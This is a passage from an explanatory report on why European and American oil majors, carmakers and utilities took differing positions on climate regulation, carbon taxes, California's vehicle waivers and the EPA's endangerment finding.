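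European and American oil companies faced different politics at home. The European Union entered the Kyoto negotiations proposing a 15% cut in emissions by 2010, and less than three weeks before Browne's speech, Britain had elected a Labour government that promised to cut carbon dioxide by 20%. BP and Shell could expect limits at home whatever they said, so they had good reason to try to shape them. Browne preferred market-based measures to regulation alone, and BP was already designing a voluntary emissions trading system with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group. In the United States, the Byrd–Hagel vote made ratification unlikely, so Exxon could reasonably hope that the country would adopt no limits.

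Shell had also learned how much public anger could hurt it. In 1995 it planned to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage buoy, in the Atlantic. Greenpeace activists occupied the buoy, German drivers boycotted Shell's filling stations, and the company gave up the plan. Later that year Nigeria's military government executed the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, who had campaigned against oil pollution in the Niger Delta, and many people blamed Shell for not doing more to save him.

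The location of a company's headquarters seems to have mattered more than the location of its customers. Exxon sold fuel in Europe under the Esso name, and it continued to oppose the Kyoto Protocol when British campaigners started a boycott of Esso in 2001, so pressure from European customers cannot be the whole explanation. BP and Shell, meanwhile, had large businesses in the United States. Headquarters may have mattered because senior managers dealt most often with politicians, journalists and investors in their own country.

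The best evidence that domestic politics influenced oil companies' positions comes from Shell. Its European headquarters and American subsidiary took opposite sides over Kyoto, even though they had the same owners and were in the same business.

Green and colleagues also found that companies making more progress tended to be based in, or sell to, places with stricter environmental regulation. *Oil companies aren’t cleaning up their act fast enough on climate*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief on the same research, describes European companies such as Shell and BP as less opposed to climate policy than Exxon and Chevron, but names Italy's Eni and Spain's Repsol as important exceptions.

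With so few companies, an explanation can easily fit by chance. Suppose researchers compare two European and two American companies on a trait that each company has a 50% chance of having. The trait will perfectly separate the Europeans from the Americans one time in eight. Researchers who check ten unrelated traits should therefore expect to find about one false explanation. Home politics is a more convincing explanation than most because it also fits the disagreement within Shell.

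### History, managers and science

Levy and Kolk (2002), in *Strategic Responses to Global Climate Change*, agreed that oil companies' first reactions were influenced by conditions in their home countries, but thought each company's history could matter too. Kolk and Levy (2003), in *Multinationals and Global Climate Change*, found that the usual economic explanations did not account well for the differences between companies.

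Solar power shows how a company's history could affect its position. Exxon started a solar business in the 1970s and gave it up in the 1980s, while BP stayed in and had 10% of the world market by 1997. Browne acknowledged that solar electricity cost about twice as much as conventional power at times of peak demand, but he thought it could compete within ten years, and he wanted BP's solar sales to reach $1 billion over the next decade. Exxon's managers had reason to be less optimistic about the same prices. But BP also left the solar business, in 2011.

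Browne's personal influence is harder to judge. In *A fractured future*, Browne (2013) recalled that other chief executives asked whether he had "lost the plot" and that the American Petroleum Institute accused BP of "leaving the church". This suggests he took a risk, though it is his own account, given sixteen years later. But Shell changed its position in the same year as BP, so BP's change probably did not depend mainly on him.

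Exxon's statements became milder after Raymond retired at the end of 2005, and by 2009 the company supported a carbon price. A new chief executive may have made that shift easier, but Exxon did not fundamentally change how it invested.

Company structure may also have mattered. Exxon made policy centrally, while Shell's national subsidiaries had considerable freedom. That freedom helps explain how Shell could hold two positions on Kyoto, but not why its headquarters supported the treaty.

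Knowledge of the science does not explain the difference. Exxon's own scientists had made mostly accurate projections of warming since the 1970s, while Browne's speech relied on the IPCC's published assessment. If anything, having its own experts may have made Exxon more confident about challenging the IPCC.

### Courts and shareholders

American companies had reason to fear that plaintiffs would use any admission about climate change against them in court. Bloomberg's *European Oil Majors Are Out-Talking American Peers on Climate* quotes ConocoPhillips as saying that European companies may make different public statements because they "operate under different financial and regulatory regimes".

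But playing down the risk can also lead to lawsuits. New York's attorney general sued Exxon, accusing it of misleading investors about the financial risks of climate change, although a judge rejected the case in 2019. In Europe, a Dutch court ordered Shell in 2021 to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024. The threat of litigation may explain why American companies chose their words carefully in the 1990s, but it does not always give companies a reason to stay silent.

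Investors also pressed companies, especially investors who expected to hold their shares long enough to lose money on stranded assets. In 2013, 72 institutions with nearly $3 trillion in assets asked Exxon which of its assets were at risk. Exxon replied in March 2014 that it was confident none of its oil and gas reserves would become stranded. Less than three years later, after oil prices fell, it removed 19% of its reserves from its books. In 2021 dissatisfied shareholders elected three new directors, but the company later expanded its oil production.

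A 2020 change in American rules let researchers test the effect of investor pressure more widely. Previously, anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year could file a resolution for other shareholders to vote on. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, raised the required holding period to three years but kept it at one year for investors with at least $25,000 of shares. This gave long-term investors relatively more influence.

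The researchers used a language model to score what oil and gas companies disclosed about their climate plans in their annual filings. They then compared 70 companies where the new rule changed the proportion of shares whose owners could file resolutions with 63 where it did not. Six of the seven measures showed no clear effect. The seventh, the score for announcing net-zero targets, rose by seven percentage points, but this rise disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the companies.

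This was a weak test of investor pressure. At one drilling company, Unit Corp, the new rule reduced the proportion of shares whose owners could file a resolution from 13.4% to 12.1%. Such a small change is unlikely to alter a company's business, and the study covered only the first year after the change.

European shareholders did not press much harder than American ones. In 2024, 78% of shareholder votes backed Shell's own transition plan, and 18.6% backed a stricter proposal from the activist group Follow This. Differences in investor pressure therefore explain little of why Shell and Exxon took different positions.

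### Whether the difference reached investment

The table gives Li and colleagues' findings on what the four companies promised and what they did. The Oil and Gas Climate Initiative is an industry group set up in 2014 to coordinate companies' response to climate change.

| | BP | Shell | ExxonMobil | Chevron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative | 2015 | 2015 | 2018 | 2018 |
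| Announced a net-zero target | 2019 | 2020 | Not by 2020 | Not by 2020 |
| Low-carbon share of capital spending, 2010 to September 2018 | Over 2% | 1.3% | About 0.2% | About 0.2% |
| Oil and gas output, 2009 to 2020 | Rose | Rose | Fell | Rose |

BP put a little over 2% of its capital spending into low-carbon energy, compared with about 0.2% for the American companies. The rest of BP's spending still went mostly to oil and gas. ExxonMobil, the only company whose output fell, produced 17% less in 2020 than in 2011. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to market conditions, since the company rejected cutting production to protect the climate.

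The European companies' statements changed much more than their spending. Shell's annual report used "low-carbon energy" and related terms 59 times in 2009 and 503 times in 2020. Shell promised to invest $1 billion to $2 billion a year in renewable energy from 2018 to 2020, but disclosed a figure only for 2020, when it spent $0.9 billion. In 2019, as it announced its net-zero ambition, BP gained access to another 58,000 square kilometers for oil and gas exploration.

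BP had met the first target for its own emissions eight years early, according to Environmental Defense's *BP Unveils Broad New Initiative To Cut Greenhouse Gases*. The group was BP's partner in the program, so it was not a neutral judge. By Browne's figures, a 10% cut in emissions from BP's operations would have reduced the combined emissions of BP and its customers by only about 1%.

Green and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different evidence. According to the 2035 Initiative, they judged companies' political positions from 1,747 calls with investors, and their conduct from six measures, including emissions, energy efficiency and low-carbon deals. They found little connection between companies' positions and their conduct. Companies became less hostile to climate policy between 2010 and 2018, but none was moving away from fossil fuels.

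The researchers describe the most ambitious companies, including Shell and Equinor, as hedging, which means spreading their risk in case demand for oil falls. If so, the hedge was very small. Suppose a company has $98 invested in oil and gas and $2 in wind farms. If a climate law halved the value of the oil and gas, the company would lose $49, and it would gain back only $4 even if the wind farms tripled in value. A company investing on this scale might learn about a new business or improve its reputation, but it would not be protected from a strict law.

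Kolk and Levy had expected companies' strategies to become more alike as the issue matured, because they competed in the same global industry and took part in the same debates. The companies' public positions did converge for a while. *Big Oil and Climate Regulation* describes how Exxon, Chevron and ConocoPhillips joined European companies in advocating carbon pricing after the Paris climate agreement of 2015. The gap in pledges widened again after 2018, when BP and Shell began setting net-zero targets.

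### The European retreat

In 2020 BP said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 and raise its low-carbon spending to $5 billion a year. Shell promised in 2021 to reduce the carbon intensity of the energy it sold by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035.

Both companies later scaled back their plans. BP reduced its planned output cut to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in February 2025. It then planned to spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas and $1.5 billion to $2 billion on low-carbon energy. In March 2024, Shell changed its 2030 target to a range of 15% to 20% and dropped its 2035 target.

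Equinor changed direction in the same month as BP, as Zero Carbon Analytics' *The energy transition in oil and gas* (2025) reported. It planned to produce 10% more oil and gas and halve its spending on renewable energy, according to CMS's *Energy Transition Report 2025* (2025). The French company TotalEnergies kept more of its earlier strategy, allocating about $4 billion a year to low-carbon energy, mainly electricity, but it also planned to increase oil and gas output by about 3% a year.

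Exxon and Chevron had fewer promises to abandon than the European companies did. Exxon bought the American oil producer Pioneer in 2024, and Chevron bought its rival Hess in 2025. In December 2025 Exxon cut its planned lower-emission investment for 2025 to 2030 from $30 billion to about $20 billion. The new plan still averages over $3 billion a year, more than BP's reduced budget, though Exxon is a much larger company and the two define such spending differently. Exxon has concentrated on carbon capture, hydrogen and lithium, which use skills it already has, and has avoided wind and solar.

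Oil prices probably explain much of the European retreat. BP made its boldest promises after the pandemic caused prices to collapse, and began to weaken those promises after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed prices up. Suppose an oil field and a wind farm each cost $1 billion. The field produces 4 million barrels a year at a running cost of $25 a barrel, so it earns $80 million a year when oil sells for $45 a barrel and $220 million when it sells for $80. If the wind farm's contract earns it $80 million a year, it matches the field at the lower oil price, but the field earns nearly three times as much at the higher one.

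CMS attributes the new strategies partly to investors' greater concern with returns. The hedge fund Elliott Management bought about 5% of BP and wanted the company to spend less on renewable energy.

Changes in home politics explain the retreat less well, because Britain and the European Union still had binding targets to reach net-zero emissions by 2050 when BP changed course. Politics abroad contributed. President Trump halted new leases for offshore wind farms in January 2025, and both BP and Equinor had been planning projects off the American coast.

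BP and Shell owned oil fields in 1997 too, and still accepted the Kyoto targets while Exxon fought them, so the retreat does not show that assets had determined the companies' positions all along. Supporting a treaty that would also bind some of their competitors cost them much less than giving up profitable fields on their own. Politics at home had changed which policies the European companies would support, but had not made other investments as profitable as oil.

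BP also cut its planned low-carbon spending more than its actual spending. Even after the cuts, its low-carbon budget for 2025 was at least twice the $750 million it reported spending in 2020, although the two figures may cover different activities.

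## Why companies ask for one rule in place of many

BP and Exxon could sell much the same oil in countries with very different climate policies. Carmakers have less freedom, because a new car that is legal to sell in one state may be illegal in the next. Companies that face different rules on the same matter in different places, known as a regulatory patchwork, often ask for a single national rule, as AI companies now do about state AI laws. Some would accept strict limits everywhere, while others mainly want to escape the strictest ones.

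### What a patchwork costs

The most obvious cost of differing rules is having to design, test and stock separate versions of a product. Companies also have to repeat paperwork and tests. If ten states each require their own $2 million test, a company pays $20 million even if all ten set the same pollution limit. A common test would save most of that money without changing the limit.

Companies also worry about competitors that don't have to follow the same rule in other places. If a carmaker builds all its cars to one state's strict standard at an extra $1,000 each, a rival that doesn't can undercut it in every other state. That gives the carmaker a reason to want the strict standard applied nationwide.

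### Floors and ceilings

A national rule is a floor if states may set stricter ones and a ceiling if they may not. A ceiling involves preemption, in which federal law displaces state or local law.

Suppose a carmaker sells 100,000 cars a year, 40,000 of them in states that plan a strict standard. Meeting that standard adds $1,000 to the cost of a car, and making a second version for those states costs another $40 million a year. Congress is considering a milder national standard that would add $500 a car.

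| Rules in force | Carmaker's cheapest response | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Change nothing | $0 |
| Strict state standard only | Make two versions | $80 million |
| Milder national standard as a ceiling | Make one milder version | $50 million |
| Milder national standard as a floor, with the strict state standard | Make every car to the strict standard | $100 million |

To decide whether to support the national standard, the company estimates the chance that the strict state standard will survive lawsuits and changes of government. It multiplies that chance by $80 million and compares the result with the $50 million cost of the national standard. The company supports the national standard if the chance is above 62.5%. At 50%, the patchwork has an expected cost of $40 million, so the company opposes the national standard. At 90%, the expected cost is $72 million, so the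 company supports it.

By the same calculation, the company would accept a national ceiling that raised the cost of each car by as much as $400 if the state standard had a 50% chance of taking effect, and by as much as $720 if it had a 90% chance. A more likely state standard can therefore lead the company to support a stricter national one. DuPont faced a similar choice in 1987 and, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, preferred a compromise treaty to stricter American rules.

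This carmaker would oppose the floor, which would cost it more than the patchwork. A rival that already makes every car to the strict standard might welcome a floor, because it would pay nothing extra while its competitors' costs rose. Both companies could truthfully say they want national standards.

Either company would spend the least if Congress blocked state rules and put no national rule in their place. A company that asks Congress to block state rules without proposing a national one probably cares more about avoiding regulation than about uniformity.

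### California's exception

American vehicle standards act as both a floor and a ceiling for state rules. California began controlling car pollution in 1957, eight years before Congress authorized federal standards. The 1965 law did not expressly preempt state rules, and other states began to act too. Manufacturers feared an "anarchic patchwork" of federal and state programs, in the words of an earlier court quoted by federal judge Beryl Howell in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*. In 1967 Congress preempted state emission standards for new vehicles but let California apply for waivers.

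To get a waiver, California must determine that its standards, taken together, protect health and welfare at least as well as the federal ones. The EPA can refuse if that determination is arbitrary, if California does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or if its standards are inconsistent with the section of the Clean Air Act on federal vehicle standards.

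Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly and give manufacturers two years' notice. The federal standard is therefore a minimum for California, while every other state must choose between it and California's. Manufacturers can build what Mondaq's *Clearing The Air* calls "federal cars" or "California cars", but no state can require a third kind.

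By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimates that the states following its standards accounted for 39.7% of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles.

California's exception also lets the rest of the country learn from the state's rules. Howell notes that the federal government largely borrowed its first emission standards from California, and that the state required on-board devices to diagnose emission problems two years before Congress did. A ceiling without exceptions would have saved manufacturers money but prevented California from trying these rules first.

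### The agreement of 2009 and the split of 2019

In 2004 California adopted the country's first greenhouse gas standards for cars, and carmakers sued to block them. In 2008 the EPA denied California a waiver for the standards, the only time it has denied one in full. President Obama took office the next year and brokered a deal that essentially applied California's rules nationwide, according to Inside Climate News' *Will Endangerment Finding Repeal Trigger New State Actions on Climate?* The EPA granted the waiver, California agreed to accept cars meeting the new federal standards, and the carmakers dropped their lawsuits.

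The carmakers' change of position fits the calculation above, because Obama's election made California much more likely to get its waiver. But General Motors and Chrysler were surviving on government loans at the time, so they could hardly have refused the president, whatever they expected California to do.

Under President Trump, the EPA proposed in 2018 to freeze the federal standards at their 2020 level and end California's authority to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. Carmakers had asked for looser standards, but this plan would probably lead to years of litigation over which rules applied. In June 2019, 17 carmakers urged the federal government and California to compromise.

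When no compromise came, the companies split. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California that their cars across the country would meet standards between the Obama and Trump versions. The EPA withdrew California's waiver in September, and in October General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the Trump administration in court.

Both groups said they wanted one national standard. The first four had protected themselves in case California won, while the other three supported a federal ceiling. General Motors left the lawsuit weeks after Joe Biden won the 2020 election, and Toyota and Fiat Chrysler's successor followed early in 2021. California had become much more likely to regain its waiver, which the EPA restored in 2022, while the companies' factories had hardly changed.

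### The dispute over waivers since 2025

In 2025 the EPA found a faster way to remove California's waivers. The Congressional Review Act lets Congress repeal a federal agency's rules without the usual 60 votes in the Senate, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026). The EPA had always said waivers were not rules, but in February 2025 it sent Congress three of them as rules, including the one for California's zero-emission car standards. Congress voted to repeal all three, and Trump signed the resolutions that June. California has sued to overturn them.

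In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including the 2009 waiver for California's first greenhouse gas standards and one for small engines such as those in leaf blowers (Legal Planet, *Judge Smacks Down EPA's Attempt to Revoke Six of California's Waivers*). On September 2 Howell ordered the EPA to restore the four waivers' earlier status while California's lawsuit continues. The Trump administration asked an appeals court on October 29 to reverse her order (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups supported the appeal four days later (Setty, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*).

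The American Petroleum Institute and the refiners' association had already joined the case on the EPA's side. Their members sell fuel, so the cost of making two kinds of car does not explain their interest. Both associations told the court that the waivers would reduce their members' sales. A strict national standard would reduce those sales even more, so the associations seem to have opposed the waivers because they allowed strict standards, not because they created a patchwork.

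### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles are now gone too. They depended on the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to the problem. The Supreme Court had held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, which requires the agency to regulate vehicle pollutants it judges dangerous.

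On February 12, 2026, the EPA repealed the finding and all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It mainly argued that the act does not authorize vehicle standards aimed at global climate change, relying partly on recent Supreme Court decisions limiting agencies' power, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The repeal directly covers only vehicles, but the EPA made similar findings for power plants and for oil and gas facilities, and Harvard's environmental law program (EELP) expects it to repeal the regulations for those sectors as well.

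The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls the agency's case weak, even though the law professor who wrote it once argued for the EPA's reading of the act in a brief for the libertarian Cato Institute. He says the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2007. When the Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of laws, he adds, it said its earlier decisions about what particular laws mean still stood. However, none of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, and it could overrule the decision.

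The repeal took effect in April 2026 and remains in force while an appeals court considers whether it is lawful. Twenty-four states have sued to overturn it, and 25 others have asked to help defend it. On October 5 the court refused to suspend the repeal or delay the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026).

Businesses are on both sides of the dispute over the repeal. The Zero Emission Transportation Association, which represents electric vehicle companies, is among those suing to overturn it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main carmakers' association, opposed suspending it. Carmakers may have opposed the suspension only because they don't want the rules to change twice during one lawsuit, so they do not necessarily support a permanent repeal.

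If the repeal survives and California loses its waivers, carmakers could face no federal greenhouse gas standard while states are barred from setting their own. The Regulatory Review's *Ending EPA's Endangerment Finding Won't End Climate Change Regulation* (2026) casts doubt on whether the repeal would stop states from regulating. It cites a 2019 case in which the Federal Communications Commission gave up its authority over broadband and tried to stop states from regulating it as well. The court held that an agency cannot preempt state law in an area it has no power to regulate. The comparison is imperfect, because Congress itself preempted state vehicle standards in 1967. States would have to persuade a court that this preemption does not cover greenhouse gases if the EPA has no authority over them.

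### Why utilities wanted the EPA to keep its authority

Many utilities opposed the EPA's carbon limits for power plants, yet their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, wanted the agency to keep its authority to set such limits. The reason goes back to 2004, when Connecticut and other states sued five electricity companies that they said were the country's largest sources of carbon dioxide. The states claimed that the emissions were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights everyone shares, and asked a federal judge to order cuts. Their claim relied on federal common law, which judges develop through their decisions where no statute applies.

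In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Cooley's *U.S. Supreme Court Bars Federal Nuisance Claims Against Large Stationary Sources* explains that a statute displaces federal common law when it addresses the same question. Congress had given the EPA the job of deciding whether and how to limit power plants' emissions. The Court added that the claim would fail even if the EPA decided not to set limits, because the agency's authority to decide was enough to displace federal common law.

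A utility could therefore be best off if the EPA had authority but rarely used it. Suppose the EPA's authority creates a 20% chance of a regulation that would cost the utility $100 million, while losing that authority would create a 5% chance of a court order costing $1 billion. The expected costs are $20 million and $50 million, so the utility should want the EPA to keep its authority. It can still lobby against every regulation the agency proposes, which would reduce the $20 million. State commissions might also be less willing to make customers pay for losing a nuisance case than for complying with a regulation.

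In a 2022 Supreme Court case over the EPA's power plant rules, the Edison Electric Institute urged the justices not to rule that the agency lacked authority over greenhouse gases. It warned that such a ruling "could fatally undermine" the protection from federal lawsuits, according to E&E News' *Killing EPA climate rule could backfire on industry*. In September 2025, the institute said repealing the endangerment finding could bring more common-law claims "regardless of the merits of those suits", according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2026).

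Utilities also had a practical reason to want a single rule. An institute official said in 2025 that electric companies "need a consistent federal framework", according to E&E News' *EPA's climate rollback plan adds to power sector instability*. A power plant may run for forty years, so its owner has to plan for several changes of government.

Oil companies have a similar interest in the EPA's authority. In 2012 a federal appeals court relied on the 2011 decision to reject a suit by the Alaskan village of Kivalina, which wanted ExxonMobil and other energy companies to pay to move it away from an eroding coast. A lawyer for industry clients told E&E News there was "a lot of concern" that the repeal would eliminate one of the best defenses against such suits. But the refiners' association joined the current case to defend the repeal. Its members would benefit directly from ending vehicle standards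 that reduce demand for gasoline, while the lawsuits are a less certain risk.

The law firm Jenner & Block, in *From Regulation to Litigation* (2026), points out that the EPA now says it lacks the authority the 2011 decision relied on. The defense might remain even if the repeal survived, because the repeal concerns the Clean Air Act's section on vehicles and the 2011 case concerned power plants. But a ruling that the act does not cover climate change at all would weaken the defense for both vehicles and power plants.

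The defense covers federal common law claims at most. Engels, Kranz and Mergen (2025) explain in *EPA's proposed Endangerment Finding rescission* that state-law claims are harder to displace because a court must find that Congress intended to preempt them. The Supreme Court left the preemption question open in 2011, and lower courts have since disagreed about whether states and cities can use their own laws to sue oil companies for climate damage.

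## Oil companies' support for a carbon tax, and its conditions

Some oil companies have offered to accept a national carbon tax if the government removed other burdens, including the threat of climate lawsuits. The best-known version came from the Climate Leadership Council, a group that former Republican officials launched in February 2017. Its backers included former secretaries of state James Baker and George Shultz. ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and Total joined that summer.

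The council proposed a tax starting at $40 a ton of carbon dioxide and rising over time, which would add about 36 cents to a gallon of gasoline. The government would return all the money to Americans as equal dividends, worth about $2,000 to a family of four in the first year. It would also charge a fee, based on carbon content, on imports from countries without comparable policies. In exchange, Congress would repeal most federal regulation of carbon dioxide, including the Clean Power Plan.

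The last part of the bargain was "an end to federal and state tort liability for emitters." Tort law lets people and governments sue those who have wrongfully harmed them. The council's lobbying arm, Americans for Carbon Dividends, put this promise on its website in 2018, but its leaders left it out of a newspaper article promoting the plan, according to Truthout's *Oil Companies and Lobbyists Say They're Ready to Solve Climate Change*.

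### The case for replacing regulations with a tax

*A Conservative Case for Climate Action* (Feldstein, Halstead and Mankiw, 2017), by two of the plan's economists and the council's head, Ted Halstead, complained that President Obama had left behind "a grab bag of regulations." Economists generally expect a carbon tax to cut emissions more cheaply than regulations would.

Suppose one factory can cut emissions for $20 a ton and another for $80, and the government wants a cut of 20 tons. If it orders each factory to cut 10 tons, the total cost is $1,000. Under a tax of $40 a ton, the first factory cuts all 20 tons for $400, because cutting a ton costs it less than paying the tax. The second pays the tax because that is cheaper than cutting, and the government returns the money to households. The government gets the same cut for less than half the cost, without having to know either factory's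 costs.

The tax has to be high enough to reduce emissions. At $15 a ton, neither factory would cut anything. Liz Perera of the Sierra Club suspected that oil companies supported a tax because they knew a small one would not affect the use of oil and gas, as she told Osborne (2020) in *BP bucks oil industry on carbon pricing*.

The economists' argument supports the liability waiver much less. If a company pays a tax that covers the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030, a lawsuit over the same ton might make it pay twice. But the lawsuits also concern fuel that companies sold decades ago, on which nobody paid a carbon tax, and what the companies told the public about that fuel.

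### What the conditions are worth

Suppose the tax costs an oil producer 10 after it raises its prices. Repealing regulations saves it 6, and a waiver saves it 8 in expected legal costs.

| Policy | Tax | Regulations repealed | Lawsuits barred | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, repeal and waiver | −10 | +6 | +8 | +4 |
| Tax and repeal | −10 | +6 | 0 | −4 |
| Tax and waiver, if regulations would have ended anyway | −10 | 0 | +8 | −2 |
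| Waiver alone | 0 | 0 | +8 | +8 |

The producer supports the complete plan and opposes it without the waiver, although the tax is the same in both cases.

A waiver can be worth this much even if the tax would raise far more money than the lawsuits. Every seller pays the tax on each new barrel, so prices rise and customers bear most of it. Damages for past sales don't make the next barrel more expensive to produce, and only the companies that lose in court pay them. A company that raised its prices to recover the damages would lose customers to its rivals, so its shareholders would bear most of the loss.

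### Paying for the campaign

In October 2018, Exxon became the first large oil company to commit money to the plan, promising Americans for Carbon Dividends $1 million over two years. The annual amount was about 4% of Exxon's usual lobbying budget, according to a news report that BP executives discussed by email in *What are our plans in light of this?* (Streett, 2018). An Exxon spokesman said the company had supported a revenue-neutral carbon price for a decade and wanted "a uniform cost across the economy."

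That December ConocoPhillips joined the council and promised the council's lobbying arm $2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Oil giant ConocoPhillips backs carbon tax push* (2018). Its chief executive, Ryan Lance, said he wanted to continue the discussion of carbon pricing. The article noted that gas producers could profit from the tax, at least in the short term.

BP and Shell each promised $1 million in May 2019, according to Axios' *The big corporate shift on climate change* (2019). BP had originally budgeted half that. In another email exchange, *Follow Up re* (Streett, 2019), its executives discussed matching Exxon and ConocoPhillips, whose pledge they put at $1 million rather than $2 million. One wrote that the increase would help show "a more meaningful and viable commitment by BP to climate advocacy." He also thought the campaign had improved, especially its work in the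 districts of important members of Congress. The extra money was to come from what BP called "Defend BP funds."

These emails suggest that BP cared about both its reputation and the campaign's chances. BP and Shell also made their funding conditional on the council seriously considering offsets, which are credits for reducing or absorbing emissions elsewhere, for example by planting trees.

### Dropping the waiver

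The council published a more detailed plan in September 2019. The tax would now rise by 5% a year above inflation, and faster if emissions did not fall on schedule. The plan would still remove federal carbon regulations on power plants, refineries and factories, but it would no longer protect companies from lawsuits. The council dropped that protection after environmental activists attacked it, according to IndustryWeek's *Exxon, J&J, P&G, Others United on Carbon Tax Plan*.

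The council also had to consider its new members and a new Congress. Halstead told the House of Representatives in *Testimony of Ted Halstead* (2019) that the founding members now included the World Wildlife Fund and the Nature Conservancy. Democrats had won control of the House, and few of them were likely to vote for a bill that ended lawsuits against oil companies.

The oil companies stayed in the council without the waiver, which the producer in the example would not have done. They may have valued the repeal of regulations more highly than the example assumes, expected to sell more gas, or doubted that the tax would ever pass. If the plan has a 2% chance of becoming law and would cost a company 4, endorsing it costs the company at most 0.08 on average, and even a small improvement in its reputation would be worth more.

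### Washington State's carbon fee

A carbon price had a better chance of becoming law in Washington State, where voters decided on Initiative 1631 in November 2018. The initiative would have charged $15 a metric ton from 2020 and added $2 a year until the state met its climate goals. The opposing campaign had raised $31.3 million by the end of October, according to Audubon, a bird conservation group. BP gave $13 million, Phillips 66 $7 million and the refiner Andeavor $6 million. Voters rejected the fee by 56% to 44%.

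BP spent thirteen times as much to defeat a $15 carbon fee in one state as it later promised to a campaign for a $40 national carbon tax.

BP's refinery at Cherry Point emitted over 2 million tons a year, so BP would have paid more than $30 million in the fee's first year. Even without the annual increases, ten years of payments would have exceeded $300 million. If BP could not have passed any of this on to customers, reducing the fee's chance of passing by about four percentage points would have justified spending $13 million. Bernton (2018), in *4 oil refiners spend big to stop Initiative 1631*, likewise estimated that four refiners that had spent a combined $25 million would save hundreds of millions over a decade by defeating the fee.

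BP's spokesman gave other reasons, telling E&P, an oil industry magazine, that the initiative was "a poorly designed policy" that would disrupt the state's economy without cutting emissions much. BP also objected to exemptions for other large emitters, including the state's only coal plant, which was due to close in 2025.

These objections have some merit. Unlike a national tax, a state fee puts local refineries at a disadvantage against those elsewhere. The initiative also spent most of the revenue on clean energy instead of returning it to households, and it did not remove any federal regulations.

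In January 2020, BP was running advertisements for a cap-and-trade bill in Washington State. A BP official told Osborne that the company had decided to engage with states "instead of waiting for a holy grail to come together." BP's support suggests that the policy's design mattered to it, but is equally consistent with a preference for paying less, because the bill would have given refineries some of their permits for free. Washington adopted a cap-and-trade law in 2021.

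Shell took no public position on the 2018 fee, but it paid dues to the Western States Petroleum Association, which led the opposition. *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (2024), a report by Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee and Senate Budget Committee, quotes an email from a Shell media manager, who wrote that the company had wanted to remain "a global champion for a carbon price while appearing neutral" on the vote. This became impossible once the public learned that Shell's money had gone to the campaign against the fee.

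The Union of Concerned Scientists (2018), an American advocacy group, blamed the result on the oil industry's spending. That probably exaggerates the effect of the spending, because Washington voters had also rejected a carbon tax in 2016. Doug Ray, who chaired a group that campaigned for carbon pricing, was not sure that BP had doomed the initiative, but thought the company "certainly hurt it."

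### The Exxon recording

In June 2021 Greenpeace released a secret recording of Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist who thought he was talking to a recruiter. According to Hart Energy, McCoy said Exxon supported a carbon tax in public because the tax would never get enough political support to pass.

Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, condemned the remarks, and the company said McCoy had not spoken for it, according to The Hill's *Senate, House Dems*. The Climate Leadership Council at first stood by Exxon but suspended its membership on August 6. Exxon called the suspension "disappointing and counterproductive," according to Energy Connects' *Exxon removed from climate advocacy group*.

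McCoy may have exaggerated to impress a possible employer, and he did not set the company's policy, but his account fits Exxon's spending. *Analysis of the Fossil Fuel Industry's Legislative Lobbying and Capital Expenditures* (2021), by House Oversight Committee staff, found that carbon pricing bills accounted for less than 0.4% of the lobbying on specific legislation since 2011 by Exxon, Chevron, Shell, BP and the American Petroleum Institute (API).

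A company that sincerely wanted a carbon tax might also have lobbied little if it saw no chance that one would pass. A political consultant told Osborne that one oil company had raised the subject in private meetings with members of Congress and found little interest in either party. Those meetings would have brought the company no publicity, so they are some evidence that it was sincere, though the story is secondhand and the company is unnamed.

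When a carbon tax has no prospect of passing, even a sincere supporter may spend little on promoting it, so low spending does not show whether a company's support is sincere. Washington's vote was a better test, but the policy being voted on was less favorable to the oil companies than the one they had endorsed.

### API's endorsement

API still opposed a carbon tax in 2019, according to Sludge's *ExxonMobil Is Still Bankrolling Climate Science Deniers* (2019), although several of its largest members had joined the council. In March 2021, API endorsed carbon pricing instead of mandates and detailed regulations, but it did not say how high the price should be.

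President Biden had taken office two months earlier, promising new limits on emissions. API's change of position therefore resembles DuPont's in 1986, when the likely alternative to a treaty was stricter American regulation. But DuPont supported limits that governments were about to negotiate, while API endorsed a general idea that Congress was not close to adopting.

The House committee's staff found that since 2015 API had filed 153 reports of lobbying for lower taxes on oil and gas companies, and none of lobbying on carbon pricing legislation. Most of that period came before API's endorsement, so these figures are weak evidence that the endorsement was insincere. But API reported no lobbying for the policy even while its members were endorsing it.

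### Boulder's lawsuit

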